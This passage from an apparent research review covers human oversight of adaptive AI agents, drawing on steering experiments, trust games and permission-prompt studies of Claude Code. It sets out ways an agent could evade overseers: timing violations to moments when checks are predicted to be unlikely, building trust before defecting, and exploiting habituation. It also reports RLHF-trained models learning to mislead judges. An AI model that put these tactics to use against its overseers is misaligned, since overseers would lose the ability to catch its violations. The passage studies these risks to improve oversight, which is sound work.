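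People were easy to steer this way because they kept finding the best reply to whatever rule they faced. If a person had held the cursor at 0.2 in every trial, a slope of 1 would have minimized the machine's cost, so the machine would have kept copying and the person's cost would have stayed at about 0.080. Participants had no reason to try this, because the instructions asked them only to keep the bar small and did not explain how the machine changed.

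### A machine that finds the person's optimum

The same approach can serve the person if the machine's designers want it to. Isa, Ratliff and Burden (2025), in *A Learning Algorithm That Attains the Human Optimum*, studied a game in which both sides have the same cost but only the person can observe it. The machine sees actions and nothing else. In the simplest version, the shared cost is

cost = ½h² + ½m²

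with its minimum where both actions are 0.

The machine keeps an estimate of the best pair of actions and improves it in rounds of two trials. In one trial, it holds m at its current estimate, and the person's choice becomes the new estimate for h. In the other, it moves m one unit for each unit the person moves h, so the person shifts both actions together. Suppose the machine's estimates are 0 for h and 0.4 for m. If it holds m at 0.4, the person's best choice is h = 0, with a cost of 0.08. If it follows the person, their best choice is h = −0.2, which lowers m to 0.2 and the cost to 0.04. The machine takes 0.2 as its new estimate for m. The next round brings the estimate to 0.1, and the error keeps halving.

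Isa and colleagues tested this version with 80 people, ten at each of eight starting points. Another 60 people played versions in which the person, the machine or both controlled two dimensions. Over ten rounds, the machine's estimates consistently approached the optimum and closely matched simulations.

A later paper, *Achieving Alignment Through Adaptive Play* (Isa, Burden and Ratliff, 2026), proves that a helper of this kind converges if the cost function meets certain conditions on its shape and smoothness. It reports tests with people and with a reinforcement learning agent in a standard pole-balancing simulation.

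Other systems estimate the person's cost function directly. *Model predictive game control for personalized and targeted interactive assistance* describes one tested with ten people performing a tracking task. When participants were active, its estimate of how much importance they gave to position levelled off within about 15 seconds. The estimate dropped rapidly when they became passive as instructed.

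An AI agent that shared its overseer's goals might similarly learn from the overseer's checks how much each kind of harm matters. The 2025 algorithm finds the minimum of whatever cost function the person's behaviour reflects. In the experiment, the researchers supplied that function and displayed the cost continuously, but an overseer who underweights rare harm would check too little, and the agent could conclude that the harm didn't matter much.

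### Applying the results to oversight

Participants led the fast machine successfully without seeing its cost or its action. Their own cost contained all the information they needed, so the agent's hidden costs are a smaller obstacle than they might seem.

Overseers rarely get such clear feedback. In a 20-second trial, the machine's action and the person's cost updated about 1,200 times, without random noise. To distinguish a 2% rate of harm from a 4% rate by the usual two standard errors, an overseer would need about 580 unchecked actions at each rate. If unchecked violations stayed hidden, the same trial-and-error learning would lead the overseer to stop checking, however fast the agent adapted.

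An agent also can't copy an overseer's policy as quickly as the machine copied a cursor. The machine got h exactly from one reading of the cursor, but an agent needs about 300 actions to estimate a checking rate of 25% to within 5 percentage points. Adaptation speed is what mattered in these experiments, and an agent that runs thousands of times faster than its overseer might still adapt slowly because it has to wait for the overseer's decisions.

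The finding about timing probably carries over better. Suppose the worked inspection game is at equilibrium, with violations in 20% of rounds, and the overseer raises the checking rate from 25% to 35%. Until the agent reacts, the overseer still loses an average of 1 point a round, so the extra checks seem useless. Once the agent has learned to comply, the loss falls to 0.35. If the overseer then cuts the rate to 10%, the loss drops to 0.10 at first but rises to 4.6 when the agent responds. An overseer who judged each change within a day, while the developer updated the agent once a month, would misjudge both changes.

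Discrete choices make it riskier to find a good policy by small adjustments. In the cursor game, a small change in the machine's slope caused a small change in the person's action. In the inspection game, an overseer facing an agent that always makes its best reply would find that checking 35% of actions is better than checking 40%, and 30% is better than 35%. But if they went below the 25% threshold, their loss would jump from about 0.25 to about 4. *Learning to Steer Learners in Games* (2025) gives such jumps as a reason the leader's problem is much harder in games with discrete choices than in smooth ones. If the agent responded erratically, the loss would rise more gradually, and the overseer could more easily notice the rise in time.

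An agent could try to steer an overseer by adjusting the rule it uses to react to them, as the machine did in the third experiment. In the worked inspection game, this would gain the agent very little more than committing first to a steady violation rate, because the limit of 0.20 a round also holds when the overseer makes the best reply to the agent's rule.

The limit protects only overseers who find the best reply. Participants in the cursor game found it within seconds because the bar moved whenever they moved. If an overseer needed a day to adjust to each new rule, comparing ten pairs of rules would take an agent 20 days instead of seven minutes. A developer with many overseers could shorten this by trying different rules on different people at the same time.

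## Experiments with algorithms trained on a model of the human

The machine in the cursor game had to try each rule on the person it was playing. A developer could instead fit a model to records of people's choices and train an algorithm by trial and error on the model. *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making* (Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan, 2020) is an early and clear demonstration that an algorithm trained this way can steer new people.

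### From records of choices to a trained opponent

Dezfouli and colleagues first had people do a task under ordinary conditions, then fitted a recurrent neural network to their choices. The network keeps a running summary of earlier rounds, updates it after each choice and outcome, and uses it to predict the next choice.

The researchers then froze the network and trained a second algorithm, the adversary, against it. The adversary controlled the rewards or the order of events, and training reinforced whatever moved the simulated person toward a chosen target. In the two-option task, they compared versions of the adversary trained for up to 900,000 steps, which would have been impractical with people.

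Finally, new people did the task with the adversary in control. In two of the three tasks, the network updated its summary from each person's real choices, and the adversary used that summary to decide what to do next.

The adversary responded to individuals, but its training had ended before the test. Only the person could learn during the session, so the experiments do not show co-adaptation, although a press release from CSIRO (2021), the Australian research agency where Dezfouli worked, describes a machine that gained insights as people played.

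| Task and aim | People whose choices trained the network | People tested | Result | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two options: make people prefer one | 484 | 157 | Chose it 70% of the time | 50%, an even split |
| Response inhibition: cause errors | 770 | 139 | 11.7 errors per person | 9.5 errors with a random order |
| Trust game: maximize the algorithm's earnings | 232 | 209 | Algorithm earned more | Random repayments, and the fair version |
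| Trust game: equalize earnings | 232 | 155 | Smaller gap in earnings | Random repayments, and the earnings-maximizing version |

### Rewards placed where people do not look

In the first task, people chose between two squares 100 times and saw after each choice whether it had earned a reward. The adversary had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square, so it could influence people only by choosing when to assign them.

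In simulated sessions, the adversary started by rewarding the target side continuously. Once the simulated person preferred that side, the adversary placed rewards on the other side in rounds when the person was unlikely to choose it. It then rewarded the target side only occasionally, which was enough to maintain the preference. If the person strayed to the other side, it rewarded the target side more often for a while.

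Dezfouli and colleagues leave the connection with known biases to future work, but the tactics fit what is known about memory and recency. Occasional rewards can maintain a preference only if people remember a good run for several rounds, and a brief increase in rewards can bring them back only if they give recent outcomes enough weight. People don't notice the hidden rewards because they see only the outcome of the option they chose.

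An agent could hide violations from an overseer in the same way. Suppose an overseer checks 25% of actions overall, but a fitted model correctly predicts a 10% chance of a check in half the rounds and a 40% chance in the other half. The agent violates in 20% of all rounds, and only in rounds where the chance is 10%. With the payoffs of the worked inspection game, it gains an average of 0.6 per violation, whereas it would gain nothing on average if checks were unpredictable. Only 8% of the overseer's checks find a violation, so an overseer who took that as the violation rate would conclude that checking was not worthwhile.

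The adversary did somewhat worse against people than against the network, which chose the target 76.4% of the time. The people tested may have differed from those who supplied the data. The network may also have been less accurate in the unusual situations that the adversary created.

An adversary loses much more influence when its model matches the player poorly. Dezfouli and colleagues trained another adversary on simulated players that followed Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning rule. It got those players to choose the target 73.4% of the time, but the network fitted to people chose it only 58.1% of the time. Against the adversary trained on human choices, the Q-learning players chose the target only 55.2% of the time. An agent trained on a model of the average overseer might therefore have little influence on an overseer with unusual habits.

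### Errors in a routine task

The second task had 350 rounds. People pressed the space bar when they saw a common shape, which appeared 90% of the time, and held back when they saw a rare one. The adversary chose when the rare shapes appeared but could not change how many there were. It had no information about the person doing the task.

People made about 23% more errors when the adversary ordered the shapes than when the order was random. The adversary put more of the rare shapes near the end, because people in the original data had pressed the bar by mistake more often as the task went on. It still spread them out, since a cluster would probably have made people alert. This tactic exploits habit and declining attention rather than memory of past rewards.

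An overseer who approves nine actions in ten with a keystroke does something similar, and an agent that could choose when to take its risky actions might wait until late in a shift. The size of the effect is less certain than it looks in the table, because the comparison group appears to be the 770 people who supplied the training data. If so, the researchers did not assign people to the two orders at random. They also excluded anyone with 32 or more errors, so the result is weak evidence about the least careful people.

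### The trust game

The third task is the closest to oversight. In each of ten rounds, an investor receives 20 units and can send any part of them to a trustee. The experimenter triples the amount sent, and the trustee returns a share of the tripled amount. People played the investor, and the adversary played the trustee and could return 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%. The investor loses part of what they sent if the trustee returns 25%, and makes a profit if it returns 50%.

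Dezfouli and colleagues trained the network on data from people who had received random repayments. These people generally invested more when the trustee had returned a larger share in the previous round. According to Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan's *Supplementary Information for Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, the best network for this task had only three units, so it summarised a person's experience in the game in three numbers.

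The earnings-maximizing adversary repaid generously at first, then sharply reduced its repayments and returned nothing in the last round. If a person invested little early on, it returned up to 75% of the tripled investment. Suppose an investor sends 4 units, which are tripled to 12, and the trustee returns 9. The trustee recovers those 9 units if its generosity leads the investor to send 3 more units later and it keeps the tripled amount.

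This tactic relies on recency, because people respond to the latest repayment, and on memory, because trust built in early rounds has to last into later ones. It resembles the late defection modelled by Perret and colleagues, who specified the pattern in advance. Dezfouli and colleagues specified only the goal, and the algorithm learned the pattern in training.

The fair adversary received no reward until the end of the game, when it lost points for any gap between the two players' total earnings. If an investor sends x units, the trustee holds 3x of the 20 + 2x units the two players then have. The trustee can equalize their earnings in that round by returning 2x − 10 units. If x is 10, it returns a third of what it holds, and both players end the round with 20 units. An equal split is impossible when x is below 5 because the trustee holds too little, so this adversary also made large early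 repayments to encourage investment.

The fair adversary repaid more than the other adversary, and people's investments rose over the rounds. But equal earnings can still be low. Each player earns 150 units if the investor sends 50 over the whole game and gets nothing back, but 300 if the investor sends all 200 and gets back half of the tripled amount. Training an agent to split gains equally with its overseer would therefore not by itself make it useful.

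Sending money is like letting an agent act unchecked, and a repayment is like good work. An overseer who relaxes after each good result could be open to the same tactic. However, investors saw every repayment immediately and could not pay to inspect the trustee's behavior, whereas an overseer can inspect the agent's work but may never learn of some violations. The game also had a fixed end, after which the trustee had no reason to protect its reputation. An agent that expects to keep working with the same overseer has more to lose by betraying the overseer's trust.

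Little data is needed. The 232 people made only 2,320 investment decisions. If 100 overseers each made 300 decisions in an eight-hour day, they would produce that many in about 40 minutes. Because the repayments were random, the experiment's data covered people's reactions to every level of generosity at every stage. Records of ordinary oversight, however, would contain few discovered violations, so a network fitted to them might poorly predict how an overseer would react to one.

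### Steering without a fitted model

Dan and Loewenstein (2019) introduced the two-option task in *From choice architecture to choice engineering*, which launched a competition to test whether quantitative models of choice could influence people more effectively than psychological principles.

*Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns* (Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem, 2025) describes the winning algorithm, which was based on a psychological principle and had no fitted model of human choice. It rewarded every second choice of the target side at first, then every third, then every fourth, then every fifth. If the person tried the other side, the pattern stopped until they returned. The algorithm mostly put the other side's rewards where a person following the pattern would miss them, and left any remaining ones until the end.

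The 262 people who faced this algorithm chose the target 69.8% of the time, almost the same rate as in the experiment by Dezfouli and colleagues. The result supports the finding that timing alone can steer people, but also suggests that a neural network may add little to a good guess about human habits. The two experiments were separate, so the comparison is approximate.

Shani-Narkiss and colleagues think that people like regularity for its own sake, but acknowledge that their experiment cannot distinguish this from other explanations, such as a dislike of uncertainty. People also had an ordinary reason to prefer the target, because it gave more rewards per choice in the outcomes they saw. Those who divided their choices fairly evenly earned 28 rewards on average, compared with 24.6 for the others.

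Simple methods can work in conversation too. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised trial in which 233 people discussed financial and emotional decisions with AI assistants. Assistants with a hidden manipulative aim shifted people's choices, and adding established psychological strategies did not clearly make them more effective.

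An agent can also learn to influence people from records, without a separate simulated person. *Learning to Influence Human Behavior with Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Levine and Dragan, 2023) tested this in a cooperative cooking game. In some recorded games, for example, a player might put a plate on the counter, and in others a player might pick up a nearby plate. From these separate events, an agent can learn to put a plate beside its partner so that the partner will serve the soup. Hong and colleagues found that agents could steer people toward better play on new tasks even though the records contained no examples of successful influence.

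*Learning to Lie* (Musaffar, Gokhale and colleagues, 2025) found that an AI assistant that learns could also make human teams' decisions worse.

### When people have longer to learn

People in the experiments by Dezfouli and colleagues did not know the adversary's aim, and in the trust game they had only ten rounds to work out its pattern. The frozen network could react to a bad repayment, but it could not learn from one game to the next that early generosity might be a trick. A person who lost money in the later rounds of one game might invest less in the later rounds of the next. The experiment therefore doesn't show how long the adversary's advantage would last.

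An investor who understood the adversary could also have exploited it. Sending 4 units in an early round and getting 9 back would leave the investor with 25 units at the end of the round instead of 20. People did learn to exploit predictable algorithms in the 40-round market game, although ten rounds would leave much less time to discover how.

*Using deep reinforcement learning to promote sustainable human behaviour* (Koster, Pîslar and colleagues, 2024) tested a similar method over a longer period, but with the aim of helping the players. Four players received resources from a shared pool and decided how much to return, and the amount they returned grew by 40%. The researchers trained networks to imitate people, then used these networks to train an algorithm that allocated the resources to maximize the players' total earnings.

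In the first experiment, 65% of groups under the trained algorithm lasted all 40 rounds, and 55% of those still had all four players active at the end. When each player's share was proportional to what they had just returned, 60% of groups lasted all 40 rounds, but none still had all four players active. The trained algorithm usually withheld resources from people who returned nothing for one to five rounds, then made them a generous offer. Its offers were a better predictor of players' later returns than players' past returns were of its offers, so to some extent it was leading them.

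Koster and colleagues later retrained the imitation networks on data that included people's reactions to the first algorithm, then used the networks to train a new algorithm. In a further experiment, 80 groups played three games in a row, each averaging about 27 rounds. Total earnings rose from the first game to the third under the new algorithm but fell under the proportional rule. This suggests that experience does not always weaken an algorithm's influence on people. But these players benefited from the algorithm and had no reason to resist it, unlike people facing the earnings-maximizing trustee.

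The first algorithm's approach still worked when the researchers turned it into a simple rule and explained it to the players. In one experiment the rule did about as well as the trained algorithm, and in another the retrained algorithm earned slightly more than the rule. Players preferred the rule and considered it fairer. An agent that helps its overseer decide when to check might likewise be able to explain its method without losing its influence.

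*Bounded Reasoning* (2026) describes an experimental design in which people are the defenders, which is closer to the overseer's role. In each of 40 rounds, they choose which part of a computer network to protect against an attacker that uses reinforcement learning. In one version, they see only the payoffs and what has happened so far. In the other, they also see the probabilities of the attacker's next moves, calculated from a model of its reasoning. Comparing the two versions can show whether people defend better when they get help predicting the attacker.

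### Noticing a trick without understanding it

People may be able to limit manipulation even if they can't work out what the other side is doing. *Mitigating Deception in a Cognitive Hierarchy with Off-Policy Counterfactual Anomaly Detection* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2024) studied this in simulations. In one game, a sender offers a receiver a share of some money in each of 12 rounds. If the receiver refuses, neither gets anything.

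The simulated receiver considers only a few simple types of sender, including one that makes random offers. A more sophisticated sender can pose as the random type by opening with a high offer and then making low ones. Since a random sender is equally likely to make any offer, the low offers do not change the receiver's belief that the sender is random. The receiver also has no incentive to refuse them, because refusals cannot influence random offers.

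Alon and colleagues had the receiver compare the offers and payoffs it observed with those it expected. For example, if offers were drawn at random from 0%, 10%, 20% and so on up to 100%, five in a row of 20% or less would occur about 0.15% of the time. A receiver that notices such a mismatch can start refusing offers, which lowers its own earnings but makes deception less profitable. This led to more equal outcomes in the simulations, but Alon and colleagues did not test the method on people. They warn that an oversensitive detector would flag deception where there is none.

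An overseer could use a similar test by making some checks at random and comparing them with the checks they choose. In the example where the agent hides its violations, 8% of the overseer's chosen checks find a violation, while 20% of random checks would. About 65 checks of each kind would separate these rates by the usual two standard errors. The overseer would not need to know how the agent predicts their checks. The agent could hide the difference by violating less often or less selectively, but it would then lose some of what it gained from the prediction.

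## Studies of people supervising AI agents

People who use coding agents already have to decide many times a day whether to intervene. Before the agent runs a command that could delete files or send data elsewhere, the user may have to approve or reject it in a permission prompt. Researchers have tested how well people make these decisions, and companies hold records of them. This evidence is closer to the overseer's job than any laboratory game. But the agents did not learn from the person checking them, so the evidence covers only the human side of co-adaptation.

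### One dangerous command among safe ones

*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports the largest controlled test. Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to work in an environment built for the study. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the text of the prompt had changed, so approving it did no damage. The testers knew they were taking part in an evaluation, but nobody had told them what it measured.

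Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected the command. Anthropic also gave the commands to auto mode, in which a classifier built on a language model reviews actions in the user's place. It blocked 937 of them, or 89%. Anthropic's totals imply this breakdown:

| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Testers rejected only six of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed. If they had reviewed the commands it allowed, the two together would have stopped 89.6% of all the commands, hardly more than the classifier alone. The software developer Simon Willison agrees that constant prompts do not lead to safe behaviour, but notes that auto mode would still have let 11% of the commands through.

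Testers rejected about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This decline looks like habituation, a weakening response to a repeated signal, but it may be exaggerated. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two rates come from different people, and the later group may have included more testers who reached 50 prompts because they approved them without reading.

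Either way, overseers like these would deter very little. In the worked inspection game, the agent gains from violating unless the overseer catches at least 25% of violations. Its average gain per violation is 0.32 at a catch rate of 17% and 0.80 at 5%. An overseer who answers every prompt but catches this few violations spends time on every action and still deters less than one who carefully checks 26% of actions.

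The testers might have done better on their own projects. They had nothing of their own to lose in the study, and they may have correctly assumed that its environment was safe. After 50 harmless commands, recent experience also gave them little reason to expect a dangerous one. The dangerous command appeared once and had no consequences, so testers who approved it could not learn from the mistake. The test therefore measures how well people notice a rare danger without warning, but it doesn't show whether they would check more if the agent became more dangerous.

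A catch rate is also hard to interpret without a false alarm rate. Someone who rejected 13.6% of all commands at random would have caught as many dangerous ones. People reject about 3% of permission prompts in ordinary use, so the testers probably did better than chance, but the two groups were different people doing different work.

Anthropic was evaluating its own product, in an article announcing that auto mode would become the default on several of its plans. An earlier Anthropic article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, is less favourable to the classifier, reporting that it missed 17% of 52 risky actions Claude had attempted in employees' sessions. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. Anthropic called auto mode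 "arguably a regression" for anyone who carefully reviews every action.

Auto mode also did better in records of real work. Among sessions from May and June 2026 that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. However, the two groups of sessions may have involved different work, and a language model graded the harm.

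People might do better if a classifier chose which actions they reviewed. Suppose one action in 1,000 is dangerous, and the classifier flags 89% of dangerous actions and 0.4% of safe ones, the false alarm rate in Anthropic's earlier tests. About 18% of the flagged actions would then be dangerous. If reviewers found out which flagged actions were dangerous, someone who remembered only the last ten actions they reviewed would have an 87% chance of remembering at least one dangerous action, compared with 1% if they reviewed everything. This is a rough estimate because the two rates come from different tests. In practice, auto mode usually sends a blocked action back to the agent, which tries another approach or asks the user. Manual approval returns only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

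### Confidence and missed defects

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) examined why people miss faults even when they check. Thirty-six people who knew Python each did six tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, had a fault that made it fail the automatic checks in two, and had a fault that those checks did not detect in the other two. Participants could read, run and change the code, or question the agent. The instructions warned them that code could pass the checks and still be wrong.

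After the first three tasks, participants saw how their solutions had performed. They fixed 10 of 36 silent defects (27.8%) before this feedback and 18 of 35 (51.4%) after it. This suggests that people overseeing an AI agent can improve within a single session. Practice may also have helped, and no group went without feedback, so the study can't isolate the effect of feedback. One participant said that failing a task made them suspect "there might be a trap in the questions", a suspicion that someone doing ordinary work might not have.

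Participants' average confidence on silent-defect tasks hardly changed, from 4.17 on a five-point scale in the first round to 4.09 in the second. In 34 of the 43 cases where they failed to fix the defect, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative, averaging 4.14 when they fixed the defect and 3.49 when they did not. They also spent longer on tasks where they succeeded (10.8 minutes, compared with 5.8), although some of that time must have been spent on the repair.

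Participants went beyond the required checks in 65 of the 71 silent-defect tasks, but much of this extra checking could not have revealed the defect. In a billing task, for example, the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example would not expose this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero. Participants investigated task-specific risks in 40 cases and produced evidence of the defect in 35 of them. They recognised the defect in 30 of those cases and misread the evidence in the other five. They fixed 26 of the 30 defects they recognised this way, and two more by other means.

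In the second round, people did extra checking about as often as in the first (91% of tasks compared with 92%), but recognised the defect in 54% of tasks instead of 31%. A log of how often they checked would not have shown this improvement.

A visible failure also seemed to make people more careful, but perhaps only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects (50%) that came immediately after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 (9%) when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from six people, so Dissanayake and colleagues treat it as suggestive. If the pattern is real, an adaptive agent could exploit it by completing one task correctly after each visible failure before committing another violation. Under the payoffs in the worked inspection game, the agent would lose an average of 1 per violation at a 50% catch rate but gain 0.64 at a 9% rate.

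More information about the agent's work does not necessarily help overseers. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of Magentic-UI, a web-browsing agent, with 12 people in each. In the first study, participants used the agent to work out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes. Ten of the 12 attempts ended with a wrong answer.

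In the second study, participants judged finished tasks using different summaries. They recognised 39% of wrong answers when the summary was a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65% when it listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The tasks were not balanced across the summaries, so the comparison is rough. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had seemed reasonable.

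The third study compared the existing display with a new one that added requirements, assumptions and links to the evidence. Each participant judged four answers with each display, half of them wrong.

| | Existing display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 73% | 77% |
| Average confidence, out of 7 | 4.17 | 4.60 |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer | 3.64 | 4.82 |
| Average time to recognise a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |

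The published averages imply that people recognised 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each display. Accuracy rose slightly with the new display only because people wrongly rejected none of the correct answers, compared with two with the existing display. The new display therefore helped people find errors faster but not more often, and made them more confident about the errors they missed. With only 12 participants, even the rise in average confidence is uncertain.

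An overseer who decides whether to look again by asking how confident they feel would often stop too soon in either group's experiments.

### Paying to verify

*Position: Uncertainty is a Strategic Signal in Human–AI Decision Making* (Doula, Herzog and colleagues, 2026) reports a 180-person pilot study that comes closer to the choice in the inspection game. An AI assistant gave a recommendation and indicated how uncertain it was, and the user could accept the recommendation or pay to verify it. Arghal and colleagues, who cite the pilot, report that users verified more and accepted roughly half as many wrong recommendations unchecked when they received feedback after each item and a scoring rule rewarded their decisions.

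The result suggests that people will check more when the interface gives them a reason to, but it doesn't show whether the feedback or the scoring mattered more. More checking also doesn't necessarily mean that their interventions are calibrated, since someone who verifies everything spends effort checking recommendations that are very unlikely to be wrong.

Participants also got better feedback than most overseers do, because they learned whether the assistant was right even when they had not verified its recommendation. The assistant followed a fixed rule for signalling uncertainty, so it could not learn when a particular user was likely to accept its advice without checking it.

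### What people approve in ordinary use

Anthropic reports that people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts in ordinary use, compared with 93% in its earlier article. A high approval rate is not necessarily a mistake, since a perfect overseer would approve 99% of commands if 99% were safe. The figure is worrying mainly because the test suggests that many people approve dangerous commands too.

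Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, a higher rate than for individual commands. This could be a sensible way to prioritize, since a single plan can determine dozens of later commands. But the two rates do not measure the same kind of caution. People may reject a plan simply because they want something different, whereas most commands are steps toward something they have already asked for.

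Many users have also reduced the number of prompts they see. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had created a rule that lets certain commands run without approval, and that share was growing by about one percentage point a week. Many of the rules were broad enough to let the agent run almost any program. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission prompts switched off.

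These exemptions make the approval rate harder to interpret. If users exempted only safe commands, the remaining prompts would be riskier on average, and a careful overseer would reject a larger share of them. Broad exemptions can also remove dangerous commands from review, which the approval rate then leaves out.

### How oversight changes with experience

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compares Claude Code users with different amounts of experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. But more experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (a turn is the work the agent does before it stops), compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions.

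Anthropic believes experienced users target their oversight better, because they watch the agent and step in when something goes wrong instead of approving each step. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* treats the change as less important and says experienced users do not intervene much more often.

The same figures could reflect habituation. People who have switched off approvals can't reject an action at a prompt, so they have to interrupt the agent to stop it. Suppose that, whatever their experience, people interrupt 1% of turns when they approve each action and 21% when they do not. If the share of turns without approvals rises from 20% to 40%, interruptions rise from 5% to 9%, as in the data, even though nobody is watching more closely. The gap between 1% and 21% may be unrealistically large, but a smaller one could still explain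 part of the rise.

Many interruptions also have little to do with preventing harm. When Claude classified a sample of 500,000, users most often interrupted to provide missing technical context or corrections (32%). The next most common reason was that the agent was slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Some users interrupted because they already had enough help or wanted to take the next step themselves.

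Selection makes it even harder to choose between the two explanations. The data on automatic approval cover people who signed up after September 19, 2025, and Anthropic published its analysis on February 18, 2026. Anyone who reached 750 sessions in that time averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have trusted the agent more from the start, and people who had bad experiences may have left. Anthropic also notes that new users have to approve each action by default, so part of the change may come from people discovering a setting they prefer. More experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more human input.

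Human involvement appears to be lower on more complex tasks among developers who build products on Anthropic's models. Anthropic estimates that a person had some involvement in 87% of the agent's actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex. If complex tasks are riskier, well-calibrated overseers would be more involved in them. But approving every step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows, and these developers may use safeguards that Anthropic cannot observe.

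Later records provide some evidence for the better-aimed explanation. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. On average, people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do and 20% of those about how to do it. Users with more expertise in the task delegated more. Each instruction from an expert led to about 12 actions, compared with five for a novice. Novices' sessions ended in success, with evidence such as passing tests, 15% of the time, compared with 28–33% for users with at least intermediate expertise.

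Claude rated each user's expertise by signs such as what they asked it to verify and whether they corrected it, so the rating is partly a measure of good oversight. A successful task can also cause harm, since code can pass its tests and still expose private data.

In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, more skilled Python programmers fixed more silent defects, but people with more experience of AI agents did no better than the others. Beginners fixed 17% of the defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. If the finding about agent experience holds in ordinary use, hundreds of sessions with an agent would not by themselves make someone a better overseer.

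A person could also get better at directing an agent while getting worse at noticing dangerous commands. The records by experience level cannot distinguish between these changes because they do not include how many dangerous actions each group faced or stopped.

### Agents that respond to their overseers

The agents in these tests could not exploit a lapse in someone's attention. Anthropic's researchers decided when the dangerous command would appear, Dissanayake and colleagues planted the defects in advance, and Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' final study used finished work. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) also used recordings. Its 22 participants did eight tasks themselves on websites with manipulative designs, and supervised the web agent Operator on another eight by watching videos of it. Recordings show everyone the same behaviour, but the agent cannot respond to the overseer.

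Some older experiments came closer to a direct test. *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2018) describes a robot that takes its human partner's trust into account when choosing actions to improve the team's long-term performance. Its model predicts that people intervene less as their trust grows. The researchers compared it with a robot that ignored trust, both online with recorded videos and in a laboratory with a real robot.

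The trust-aware robot therefore chose actions partly for their effect on later interventions, as a strategic agent might. But the researchers had both robots succeed at every grasp, so the experiments could not test whether people would catch failures by a robot that had earned their trust. The trust-aware robot also followed a policy that the researchers had computed in advance, so it did not learn a new one from each person.

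More recent agents use records of when people intervened. *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026) uses 400 records of people and agents doing web tasks together to build models that predict when users with different collaboration styles will intervene. These models were 61–63% more accurate than the baselines. In a study with live agents, users rated agents with these models 36.8% more useful than agents without them.

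An agent that can predict interventions can avoid interrupting people unnecessarily. It could also use its predictions to act when people are unlikely to stop it, much as Dezfouli and colleagues' adversary hid rewards where people would not look. Ratings of the agent's usefulness would not reveal this, and might rise if the agent drew less attention to its mistakes.

*Human Interventions as Labels* (2026) describes how an overseer's interventions can help researchers find and adjust the computations that determine whether a language model asks or acts. The aim was to reduce how often the overseer had to intervene. The models in the study asked needless questions on 82–93% of unambiguous requests. But the overseer was a set of fixed rules, much as it was a trained model in Overman and Bayati's Oversight Game. People only checked whether the rules' verdicts agreed with human judgement. The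 researchers leave training on real human records as the next step.

Training on human judgements can make oversight harder. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) studied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model toward answers that people are expected to prefer. Participants had between three and ten minutes to judge whether an answer was correct. After training, the models were no better at the tasks, but the rate at which participants accepted wrong answers rose by 24.1% on a question-answering task and 18.3% on a programming task. The researchers had not trained the models to mislead anyone. However, the models had adapted to human preferences in general, not to the particular person judging them.

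Agents can respond to oversight within a session without further training. For example, when auto mode blocks an action, Claude receives the reason and usually looks for a safer approach. But a classifier makes that decision, and Anthropic's figures do not show whether Claude's proposals change with a particular user's habits.

People have overseen agents that learned from them. In *Trial without Error* (2017), for example, Saunders and colleagues had a person block dangerous actions by a reinforcement learning agent, which learned from those blocks. The experiment tested whether the agent could learn safely, but didn't test how the person learned when to check. No known experiment has tested whether people learn to intervene at the right times while an agent adapts to their checks.

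The catch rates in this section come from studies in which the timing of risks did not depend on how closely people were paying attention. An agent whose interests conflicted with the overseer's could learn to wait until the person stopped reading the prompts. If the agent shared the overseer's interests, it could use the same knowledge to ask fewer questions and draw attention to the commands that matter. People would adapt too. Participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' study nearly doubled their success rate after one round of feedback, but the defects did not change in response.
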